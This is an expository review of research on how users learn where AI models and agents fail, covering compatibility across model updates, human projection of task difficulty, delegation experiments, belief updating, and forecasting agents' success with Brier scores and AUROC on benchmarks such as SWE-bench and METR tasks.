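With explanations, participants made better choices about when to use the AI and also found ways around its weaknesses. Some used their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the AI would keep working. Bansal's workers, by contrast, could only accept Marvin's label or compute the answer themselves.

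### Updates that break what users have learned

A new version of an AI can make a user's knowledge of its failures out of date. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to rely on a diagnostic model for older patients. An update raises the model's overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces new errors on older patients. Unaware of these errors, the doctor may keep trusting the model for those patients.

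In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this by extending the assembly-line game to 150 rounds and raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% at round 75. For some workers, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might have failed on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares after it. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right.

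The first kind of update raised workers' scores, but the second lowered them below the level the researchers expected without any update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. The researchers projected that level from an earlier experiment. Bansal explains that the projection assumes workers had stopped improving by round 75. If they were still improving, the real drop in scores from the second kind of update would be larger.

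The short length of the game makes this result likely. A worker who knows the boundary perfectly earns an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the more accurate Marvin adds only 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. A worker who accepts one new error loses 16 cents, more than the whole gain. Someone who accepted five errors before learning the new boundary would need about 400 objects to recover the loss. An update that hurts users in a short game could therefore still help them over months of regular use.

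A user who never notices the change can lose much more. Suppose Marvin now fails on 15% of objects, all ones it used to get right. A worker who sticks to the old rule accepts 80 of every 100 labels, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong. The worker earns 20 cents in total, compared with $3.20 before the update. The same worker would also fall into Gans's abstention trap by continuing to compute answers for objects that Marvin can now label correctly.

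Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained old models on 200 examples and new ones on 5,000 to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would fail to repay or hospital patients would die. Compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, although every new model was better at ranking cases by risk. At 40%, the new model can be more accurate than the old one only if the old one was right on less than 62.5% of cases.

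Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on the examples the old model got right

A higher λ makes the new model more likely to succeed where the old model did. In these tests, developers could gain a good deal of compatibility with little loss of performance, but further gains in compatibility lowered performance more noticeably.

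An agent's compatibility score needs a different baseline, because even an unchanged agent doesn't repeat all its successes. If a developer runs each task once before an update and once after it, an unchanged agent's expected score is the chance that it succeeds again on a task it did the first time. For an agent that averages 50% and has an ICC of 2/3, that is about 83%. A score of 83% therefore wouldn't suggest that the update had broken anything, but a score of 60% over many tasks would. To find out which tasks the agent now does worse, a user has to run the new version several times on each task that the old version could do.

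## How people carry a success or failure over to other tasks

Workers in the assembly-line game saw the same few kinds of object repeatedly, but an agent's user sees only a handful of results and has to guess how the agent will do on tasks they haven't tried. That guess can be wrong even if the agent fails on the same tasks every time. For example, someone who sees such an agent fail one simple task may decide not to give it ten harder tasks that it would always have solved.

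Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses across 79 kinds of test question. Each person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and then estimated again. For most randomly drawn pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change, so the researchers had to search for pairs where it did.

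When people do generalise, a better model can serve them worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics will give it single-variable calculus too, and will get a larger share of wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the guesses they had collected and found that, when mistakes had serious consequences, larger language models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

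### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make these guesses by assuming that an AI has a single level of ability and that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for the AI. They call this *human projection*. It leads people to treat a failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability and a success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability.

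An invented example shows why this works for people. A strong student passes 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and a weak student passes 70% and 10%. A teacher who starts with even odds on which student it is sees one result:

| Result | Chance for the strong student | Chance for the weak student | Teacher's belief that the student is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a hard question | 50% | 10% | 83% |
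| Passes an easy question | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| Fails a hard question | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Fails an easy question | 5% | 30% | 14% |

The same reasoning misleads anyone who applies it to an AI whose failures don't depend on how hard people find the task. Dreyfuss and Raux tested one such AI, the 2023 version of ChatGPT, on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult, but it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty for people, including the easiest.

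They then paid 911 people for accurate forecasts of ChatGPT's results. The average forecast was 80%, almost exactly right. But the forecasts fell from about 90% on the questions people found easiest to about 65% on the hardest, while the true rate was roughly flat. A user relying on these forecasts who needed a success rate above two thirds, as in the earlier delegation example, would have needlessly avoided giving ChatGPT the hardest questions.

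Next, participants saw how ChatGPT had done on one other question and revised their forecast for a hard question. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply that a success on one of the hardest questions raised the forecast by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy question lowered the forecast by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this habit a mistake in general, since a user who knows nothing about an AI needs some starting assumption. How badly it misleads users depends on the range of tasks. Human effort predicts agents' failures fairly well across METR's whole range of task lengths, but it predicted them hardly at all among GPT-5's two-hour tasks.

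In a field experiment, the same habit made people react to how strange an error looked. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with Dewey, a chatbot that matches each question to an answer in a vetted library. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless, because Dewey had matched the wrong question. Half the parents saw misunderstandings that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. The other half saw odder ones, such as advice on brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two sets of answers equally useless.

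The odder errors lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the other errors did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the odder errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its quality can't explain the gap. The effect on later use is much less certain, because only about 6 parents in one group and 15 in the other asked Dewey anything in the next three weeks.

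Raux suggests in MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025) that developers could train models to avoid the errors that damage trust most, even if average quality fell somewhat. That would keep more people using a good chatbot, but it would help them predict its failures only if the remaining errors occurred where people expect them.

### Late adoption, then overuse

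Someone who believes an AI has a single level of ability has no reason to use it for some tasks and not others. If it beats people at hard tasks, they will conclude that it is more able than people and should beat them at easy tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a user who assumes tasks are as hard for an AI as they are for people never settles on using the AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that is the best policy.

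In their adoption experiment, people succeeded on 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones. Suppose an AI is equally good at both kinds and gradually improves. In the simplest logistic version of the model, with equal numbers of each kind, the user estimates ability from the total score alone. People average 50.5%, so the AI looks more able than people once it passes that figure:

| AI's success rate on both kinds | Best policy | Where a user who projects completely can settle |
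|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | Don't use it | No use |
| 23% to 50.5% | Hard questions only | No use |
| 50.5% to 78% | Hard questions only | Use for everything, or no use |
| Above 78% | Use for everything | Use for everything, or no use |

The model predicts that the user adopts the AI too late and then uses it too much, but Dreyfuss and Raux did not test this sequence by letting an AI improve. "No use" is possible in every row because a user who never tries the AI stays in Gans's abstention trap.

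They did test the overuse. The AI had a success rate of 66% on both easy and hard questions, which puts it in the third row. Participants assigned 60 questions one at a time to the AI or to a random person, saw each result, and then chose who would answer ten more of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. For the other 58, it was a "black box". With Morgan, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice, which was to use the AI only for hard questions. With the black box, 15% chose the AI for everything and 73% made the best choice.

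Bad luck could account for many of the wrong choices. A participant who sent 15 easy questions each to the AI and to people would see the AI do at least as well about 30% of the time. But luck should affect both groups alike, so the gap between them suggests that a human-like presentation encourages projection. In an earlier, larger round with 309 participants, there was also less overuse with the black box, but no more people made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that round misjudged which questions were hard for people, so they labelled the two kinds of question "grade school" and "high school" in the second round.

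Overusing the AI hurt scores less here than underusing it. Over the 20 final questions, the best policy yields an average of 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 for always using the AI and 10.1 for never using it.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

If people take failure on an easy task as a sign of low ability, they should also pay less for an AI that fails easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 people and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each person watched the tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The tool failed on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Each person then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

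More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The diagrams' difficulty made little difference. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after those on hard ones, a gap that chance could easily produce.

This is weaker evidence against projection than it seems. Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, but raising the error rate from 10% to 50% changed bids by only 6 cents. The results don't rule out a difference of 3 cents, which is about the effect of two extra errors.

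An average bid also can't show whether people learned where the tool fails. Someone who noticed that it failed only on simple diagrams should bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, and someone who saw it fail only on complex diagrams should do the reverse. The new diagrams included two simple ones, two complex ones and four in between, so both people could make the same average bid even if they knew exactly where the tool fails.

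Differences in design could also explain the conflict. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw one result and had to infer the AI's ability from it. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten results and a summary of the error rate, so they had less to learn from the tasks' difficulty. The studies differed even more in their range of difficulty. Fewer than 10% of people failed the easy mathematics questions, and more than three quarters failed the hard ones. The diagrams had between three and seven boxes, and a person could draw any of them with some effort, so a failure on the most complex diagram may have seemed almost as surprising as a failure on the simplest.

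The outcomes differed as well. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, Anthis and colleagues' participants lost more confidence after errors on easy tasks, as projection predicts. That result is barely significant in a one-sided test and would not reach the usual threshold in a two-sided one. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a strange pattern of errors can lower people's opinion of a tool without lowering what they will pay for it, as long as the pattern is clear. For example, calculators can't do most of what a person can, but people still readily use them for arithmetic.

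Familiarity with AI may matter too. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five errors on easy tasks lowered bids significantly more than five errors on hard tasks. This result comes from an exploratory search through dozens of comparisons. The researchers corrected for the number of tests, but the finding still needs to be replicated.

People reacted weakly to the number of errors, whatever the kind of error. If the tool kept its demonstrated success rate, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. People's bids for that chance fell by only 6 cents, compared with the 20-cent drop in its value. Part of the gap may come from people's doubts about their own instructions, which they couldn't resolve from the tool's record.

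### From one kind of task to the next

People also change their beliefs slowly when they report them directly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with one simulated AI on three kinds of task, ten times each. The AI was right on 30% of grammar checks, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. In every trial, the participant chose whether to let the AI answer, found out whether it was right, and gave a new estimate of the chance that it would be right next time.

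The researchers compared these reports with Bayes' rule, using the beta distribution described earlier. Before each kind of task, they asked participants what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. The responses show how firmly each person held their starting belief. For example, someone who starts at 70% and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier results should lower it to 7/11, or 64%, after one failure.

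**Slow updating.** Participants updated their forecasts in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the person in the example sees the grammar AI succeed three times in ten. Bayes' rule would lower their forecast to 50%, but updating half as far would lower it only to 60%. Ten trials are too few to bring either forecast close to the true rate of 30%.

The average of one half combines two very different responses. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the reports didn't change after a result. Those that did change moved by about 95% of the amount Bayes' rule gives. The 95% figure excludes the reports that didn't change, so it doesn't show that people are nearly perfect learners.

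Some reports may have stayed the same because people rounded. If the person in the example still believes 70% by the tenth result, they should raise their estimate by only 1.5 points after a success or lower it by 3.5 after a failure. Few people would bother to change 70 to 71.5. People were more likely to change their reports when a result was further from what they expected.

Participants carried their beliefs about the AI from one kind of task to the next. Someone whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one kind started the next about 3 points higher. General optimism about AI could explain some of this link, but probably not all of it, because the order of tasks was random and the AI's actual accuracy on one kind also predicted the starting belief for the next. Accuracy predicted that belief only when the analysis left out the belief at the end of the first kind.

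Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark, which is too strict for a user who knows that one AI is doing all three jobs. The right amount of carry-over depends on how strongly success on one kind of task correlates with success on another across the AIs that the user might meet, and it is zero only if the two are unrelated. The experiment shows that people carry beliefs over, but it doesn't show that carrying over 3 points in 10 is too much.

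*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* gives a better reason to suspect that people generalize too much from an AI's success or failure on one task. This 2023 study found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

This is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers don't change people's beliefs about other questions. Their participants saw one answer, while Biswas and colleagues' participants could form a general impression from ten results, and still carried over less than a third of it.

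People's odds of delegating to the AI rose by about 21% with each 10-point increase in their belief in the AI and fell by about 14% with each 10-point increase in their self-confidence, with the other belief held fixed. A belief carried over from a task that is a poor guide to the current one therefore affects which work people give the AI.

### Handing over unseen, or judging a visible answer

A user who can see an AI's answer before accepting it depends less on such forecasts. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied the same people both when they could see the answer first and when they could not, in a trivia tournament for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Teams drafted two agents for each round without knowing which models the agents used.

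In one part of each game, an agent could answer on its team's behalf before anyone had seen its answer. A wrong answer could lose the team points and bar it from answering that question again. The team's only defence was to mute the agent for the rest of the game. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but 73% of the decisions came later than the best moment and 18% came earlier. The early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average, in rounds of about 20 questions.

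The best moment to mute an agent here is the one a team with perfect foresight would choose. A team that knows nothing about an agent has to see some failures first, so muting late isn't necessarily poor judgement. Muting also forces the all-or-nothing choice that Dreyfuss and Raux's model predicts, because a team couldn't silence an agent on music and still let it answer literature questions. Teams did, however, mute more in rounds on subjects where the agents were weak.

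In the other part, each team gave its own answer first, then saw both agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and made a final choice. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an agent's correct one, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 1.7% of cases.

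These percentages can't be compared directly with the muting results, since one muting decision covers many questions and the benchmarks differ. But when players could see an answer, they had some evidence to judge it by. When they relied on their own knowledge of the subject, their decisions were right 92.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% when they relied on the agents' stated confidence.

Seeing the agents' answers could also mislead teams. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right answer, the team missed it 64.5% of the time. But players got better at choosing between agents that disagreed, going from 27.1% correct choices to 75.0% over the tournament.

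### Whether the same task would fail again

All of these experiments vary how often an AI errs or on which tasks, but few experiments anywhere vary whether it would fail the same task again. Dreyfuss and Raux put each mathematics question to ChatGPT once, so nobody knows which failures it would have repeated on a second attempt. Biswas and colleagues placed the AI's errors at random among the ten trials of each kind and offered no second attempt.

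After an agent fails a task, the easiest check for a user is to run the same task again. Someone who knows that the agent averages 80% on easy tasks should still expect 80% on the next easy task after seeing it fail one, whether or not it would fail that one again. A user who assumes that tasks are as hard for the agent as they are for people would lower their expectations in either case, and only a rerun could show that the failure was bad luck.

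Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which a tool's errors either depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or occur at random. They expect people to rely less on a tool whose errors have no visible pattern than on one that fails in a strange but obvious way. The follow-up would test whether people can foresee a failure. To test how people respond to repeatable failures, it would also have to let participants run the same diagram twice.

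## Forecasting which tasks an agent will fail before it runs

Rerunning a failed task shows whether the failure repeats, but it can't prevent the first failure. Avoiding the first failure requires a forecast before the agent starts. The forecast can be based on the task's description and files, results on other tasks, or the agent's own estimate of its chances.

### Visible differences, hidden differences and chance

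The ICC counts all the differences between tasks together, but a forecaster can see only some of them in the tasks' descriptions.

Suppose an agent averages 50% on 100 tasks. It always succeeds on the 20 that involve filling in a standard form and always fails the 20 that involve reading a scanned image, which it can't do. The other 60 look alike. The agent always solves 14 of these, always fails another 14 because the tests check a folder it doesn't use, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 32.

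| Tasks | Number | Success rate (p) | Best forecast from the description (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forms | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Scanned images | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Look alike, always solved | 14 | 100% | 50% |
| Look alike, never solved | 14 | 0% | 50% |
| Look alike, even chance | 32 | 50% | 50% |

Here q is the average success rate of all the tasks that look the same to the forecaster. The total variance then splits into three parts:

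m(1 − m) = Var(q) + mean of (p − q)² + mean of p(1 − p)

Var(q) measures the visible differences. For the 40 forms and images, q differs from the average by 0.5, so Var(q) = 40 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.10. The mean of (p − q)² measures the hidden differences. These affect 28 tasks and add 28 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.07. Chance between runs affects 32 tasks and adds 32 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.08. The total is 0.10 + 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.25.

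Reruns can't separate the differences between tasks that show in their descriptions from those that are hidden. In this example, reruns give an ICC of 0.17 / 0.25 = 0.68, and they would give the same figure if the descriptions revealed every difference or none. Which differences are hidden also depends on the forecaster, since someone who had read the tests could foresee the 14 failures caused by the folder.

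### The lowest Brier score anyone can expect

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the results, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. If a task has success rate p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Forecasting exactly p makes (f − p)² zero, but no forecast changes p(1 − p), so the mean of p(1 − p) is the lowest Brier score a forecaster can expect. This minimum is 0.25 for the coin-flip agent and 0 for the fixed-subset agent. A forecaster can score lower on a few tasks by luck or by foreseeing a chance event, such as an outage of a web service the agent needs.

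In the example with 100 tasks, a forecaster who knows only the average success rate gets a score of 0.25, one who reads the task descriptions gets 0.15, and one who knows each task's success rate gets 0.08.

A forecast close to 0% or 100% can be right only if the agent gets nearly the same result every time. But consistent results don't guarantee that such a forecast is possible before the run, as the example of the misplaced scripts showed.

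Many studies instead report AUROC, another name for the discrimination score in the Princeton study (0.5 is no better than guessing). Random variation between runs limits AUROC too. In the example, a forecaster who reads the task descriptions scores 0.82, and one who knows the agent's success rate on every task scores 0.95. No forecaster can expect to score above 0.5 for the coin-flip agent.

### Rating METR's tasks on 25 factors

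Task length is a poor predictor of which two-hour tasks an agent will solve, so in 2026 an analyst looked for other features that might predict this better. The analyst placed GPT-5.4 in the working environment of each of METR's longer tasks and had it rate the task on about 25 factors, mostly with a yes or no. The factors included whether an agent can check its own score with little effort, whether the task resembles what models train on, and whether mistakes are easy to undo. The analyst then compared these ratings with how far four models' success rates differed from what the curve for task length predicts. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

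Only one factor, whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a statistically significant link with success in the expected direction. That link was barely significant, and on only one of three measures. The three factors the analyst had named in advance as the most promising had small effects, one of them opposite to the expected direction. Most of what makes a task easier or harder than its length suggests therefore remained unexplained.

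Better ratings might still reveal a pattern. GPT-5.4 rated the tasks without seeing the reference solutions, and yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure of properties like how familiar a task is. Errors in the human times also distort the comparison, as they did in Moss's analysis of METR's data. Averaging over four models hides tasks that are hard for only one of them. The analyst, who has read many of the agents' transcripts, still suspects that agents do best on tasks that resemble their training or let them improve a solution in small steps.

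### Predictors trained on past results

A statistical model can combine many weak clues. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained 492 predictors to forecast whether a language model would answer an exam question correctly, one for each combination of 41 language models, four ways of turning the question's text into numbers, and three kinds of classifier. Most predictors did little better or worse than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7. Forecasts were weaker on questions from a benchmark that the predictors hadn't been trained on.

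Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, got better results by describing what each question demands. A language model rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and how unusual the question is. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more, and another rating covers how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers trained a predictor on these ratings for each of 15 language models and compared it with two others that used the text directly. The table gives the average AUROC:

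| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Text turned into numbers | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The last predictor did no better than guessing on unfamiliar benchmarks, so it had probably learned which benchmarks are hard rather than what makes a question hard. The ratings did better, but their AUROC for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model, still fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

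These models answered single questions. An agent also has to find its way around files and tools, so a task's description leaves out more of what makes it hard. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, studied four benchmarks of agents' coding work. They used item response theory to estimate each agent's ability and each task's difficulty from past results, then trained a model to predict difficulty from a language model's ratings of the task. The table gives the AUROC on tasks left out of the training:

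| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Ratings of the description | Ratings that also use the code, tests and solution | Difficulty fitted to the actual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

A benchmark's designer has the tests and a reference solution, but a user with a new task usually has neither. The relevant column for that user is the one for ratings of the task description, and on GSO, adding those ratings to the agent's average does not improve the forecast. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, their best predictor scored 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 when using only the model's average on other benchmarks.

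The agent's average success rate scores well above 0.5 in this table because the table pools results from many agents. Successes come more often from strong agents and failures from weak ones, so a forecaster can rank many pairs of a success and a failure correctly without knowing anything about the tasks. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) got an AUROC of 0.715 on data from 17 benchmarks even when they gave every task the same difficulty.

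A user who already has an agent needs to know which tasks are harder for it, so Krsteski and Meyer measured how well a predictor ranks tasks by difficulty within a benchmark. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason about each task without attempting it, then measured five small models' uncertainty about each next token of that reasoning. The predictor combines this uncertainty with other features, such as the structure of the task's text.

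Over 5,230 tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 when it didn't. The predictor therefore explained about 16% of the variation in difficulty ranks on familiar benchmarks and 5% on unfamiliar ones (the squares of the correlations). In a related test, similar predictors picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark about 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unfamiliar ones.

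Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the target, since most agents had tried each task only once. The target also measures how hard a task is for agents in general, so even a perfect prediction of it would miss tasks that are unusually hard for one agent.

When agents' results differ from the forecast, the gap can reveal something about a task that the predictor missed. Krsteski and Meyer's predictor rated one SWE-bench issue as about average in difficulty, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. OpenAI's audit had found that the issue's description lacked information the tests required. Another issue, which OpenAI had discussed as a case of memorisation, was easier for agents than predicted. Two examples can't show how often such gaps are informative, and finding them requires running the agents first.

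### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent's forecast of its own success may contain information about its abilities that no rating of the task can capture. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

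A second experiment was designed to give every model a 50% success rate. On average, half of the tasks came from a set that all the models had solved and half from a set that all had failed, which makes each model close to a fixed-subset agent. Each model could accept or decline nine tasks offered in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. A model with perfect forecasts would accept half the offers and earn an average of 50 cents per offer, while one that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average.

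GPT-4.1 stayed highly overconfident and made roughly no profit. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It now declined tasks when its forecast was lower, though its forecasts had not become better at separating the tasks it would solve from the ones it would fail. Every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%, even after the model had been shown its own failures. Success is probably harder to forecast in ordinary work, because these offers left out all the tasks that some models solve and others don't.

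*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on longer work, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before the run, a copy of the model could read the task and the code but couldn't change or run anything. After the run, another copy reviewed the finished patch.

| Model | Success rate | Average forecast before | AUROC before | Brier score before | Average confidence after | AUROC after | Brier score after |
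|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Always forecasting each model's true success rate would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. All three models' forecasts before the run scored much worse, mostly because of overconfidence. A user could correct for this by subtracting a model's average overestimate from each of its forecasts, but would need a record of past results to calculate that average. The correction lowers the three scores to about 0.21, 0.18 and 0.20, so only GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts would then beat the constant forecast, and only slightly.

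Faulty tests explain some of the overconfidence. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken, and an agent can't foresee a bad test. But even if the tests had wrongly rejected correct patches from every agent on all of those tasks, the true success rates would have been about 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the forecasts.

Asking three models didn't help either. On 87% of the tasks, all three made the same prediction of success or failure before the run, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

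Seeing the finished patch made the models slightly worse at telling successes from failures, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the forecast before the run was a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The reviewer saw a plausible patch and gave it 82%, but it failed. Asking reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident. It may also have helped Gemini and Claude spot failures, but it lowered GPT's confidence in good and bad patches alike.

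Confidence during a run is no more reliable. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.5 estimate the agent's chance of success. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at three quarters, and fell about as much on tasks the agent solved as on those it failed. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models instead grew more overconfident as they worked. Those models were judging their own work, which may account for the difference.

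### When to use a forecast and when to use past results

A forecast can prevent the first failure, and a tally of past runs can't. That matters most when a failure does lasting harm or when the task will never come up again. In the example with 100 tasks, suppose that a success gains 1 point and a failure loses 2, as before, and that the same tasks come up every week. The table compares three users:

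| Approach | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate only the standard forms | +20 | +20 |
| Try everything, then delegate what succeeded | −50 | +26 |
| Delegate the forms, skip the images and try the other 60, then delegate what succeeded | −10 | +26 |

By reading the descriptions, the third user avoids losing 40 points in the first week, because they don't have to find out by trial that the agent can't read images. But a user who relies only on descriptions will never find the 14 other tasks that the agent always solves. A user who tries the 60 unclear tasks loses an average of 30 points in the first week, but makes up that loss by the fifth week if they drop each task as soon as it fails.

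A forecast also lets a user choose how much risk to accept, by delegating only the tasks whose forecast probability of success is above a chosen level. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate this with two invented systems. One is right 66% of the time and its forecasts have a Brier score of 0.132 (lower is better), while the other is right 50% of the time and its forecasts have a Brier score of 0.029. The less accurate system is more useful to someone who can tolerate few errors, because its forecasts identify most of the tasks it will get right. The researchers' real predictors were much weaker, and the share of questions a user could safely accept dropped sharply when the required accuracy rose from 80% to 90%.

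For a task that recurs, even one past run can predict the next result better than a good description of the task. The results of two runs of the same task have a correlation equal to the ICC, so knowing one reduces the squared error in predicting the other by a fraction equal to ICC². In the example, that reduction is 0.68², or 46%, compared with 40% from the descriptions. For GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, where the ICC is about 2/3, one run reduces the error by about 44%, while task length reduces it by about 2%.

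Krsteski and Meyer estimate that forecasting the difficulty of 100 tasks uses 4 million tokens, while running each task ten times uses 100 million. But running each task once would use only 10 million, and it would pick up hidden differences that the forecast misses.

Other agents' results can help predict whether an agent will fail a task it has never tried. Ge and colleagues predicted how new combinations of model and scaffold would do, using only the share of other agents that had solved each task. The AUROC was 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.84 on Terminal-Bench. Adding information from earlier results about the model and the scaffold separately raised it to 0.93 and 0.92. Public benchmarks have results from other agents, but a company's own tasks usually don't until someone has run an agent on them.
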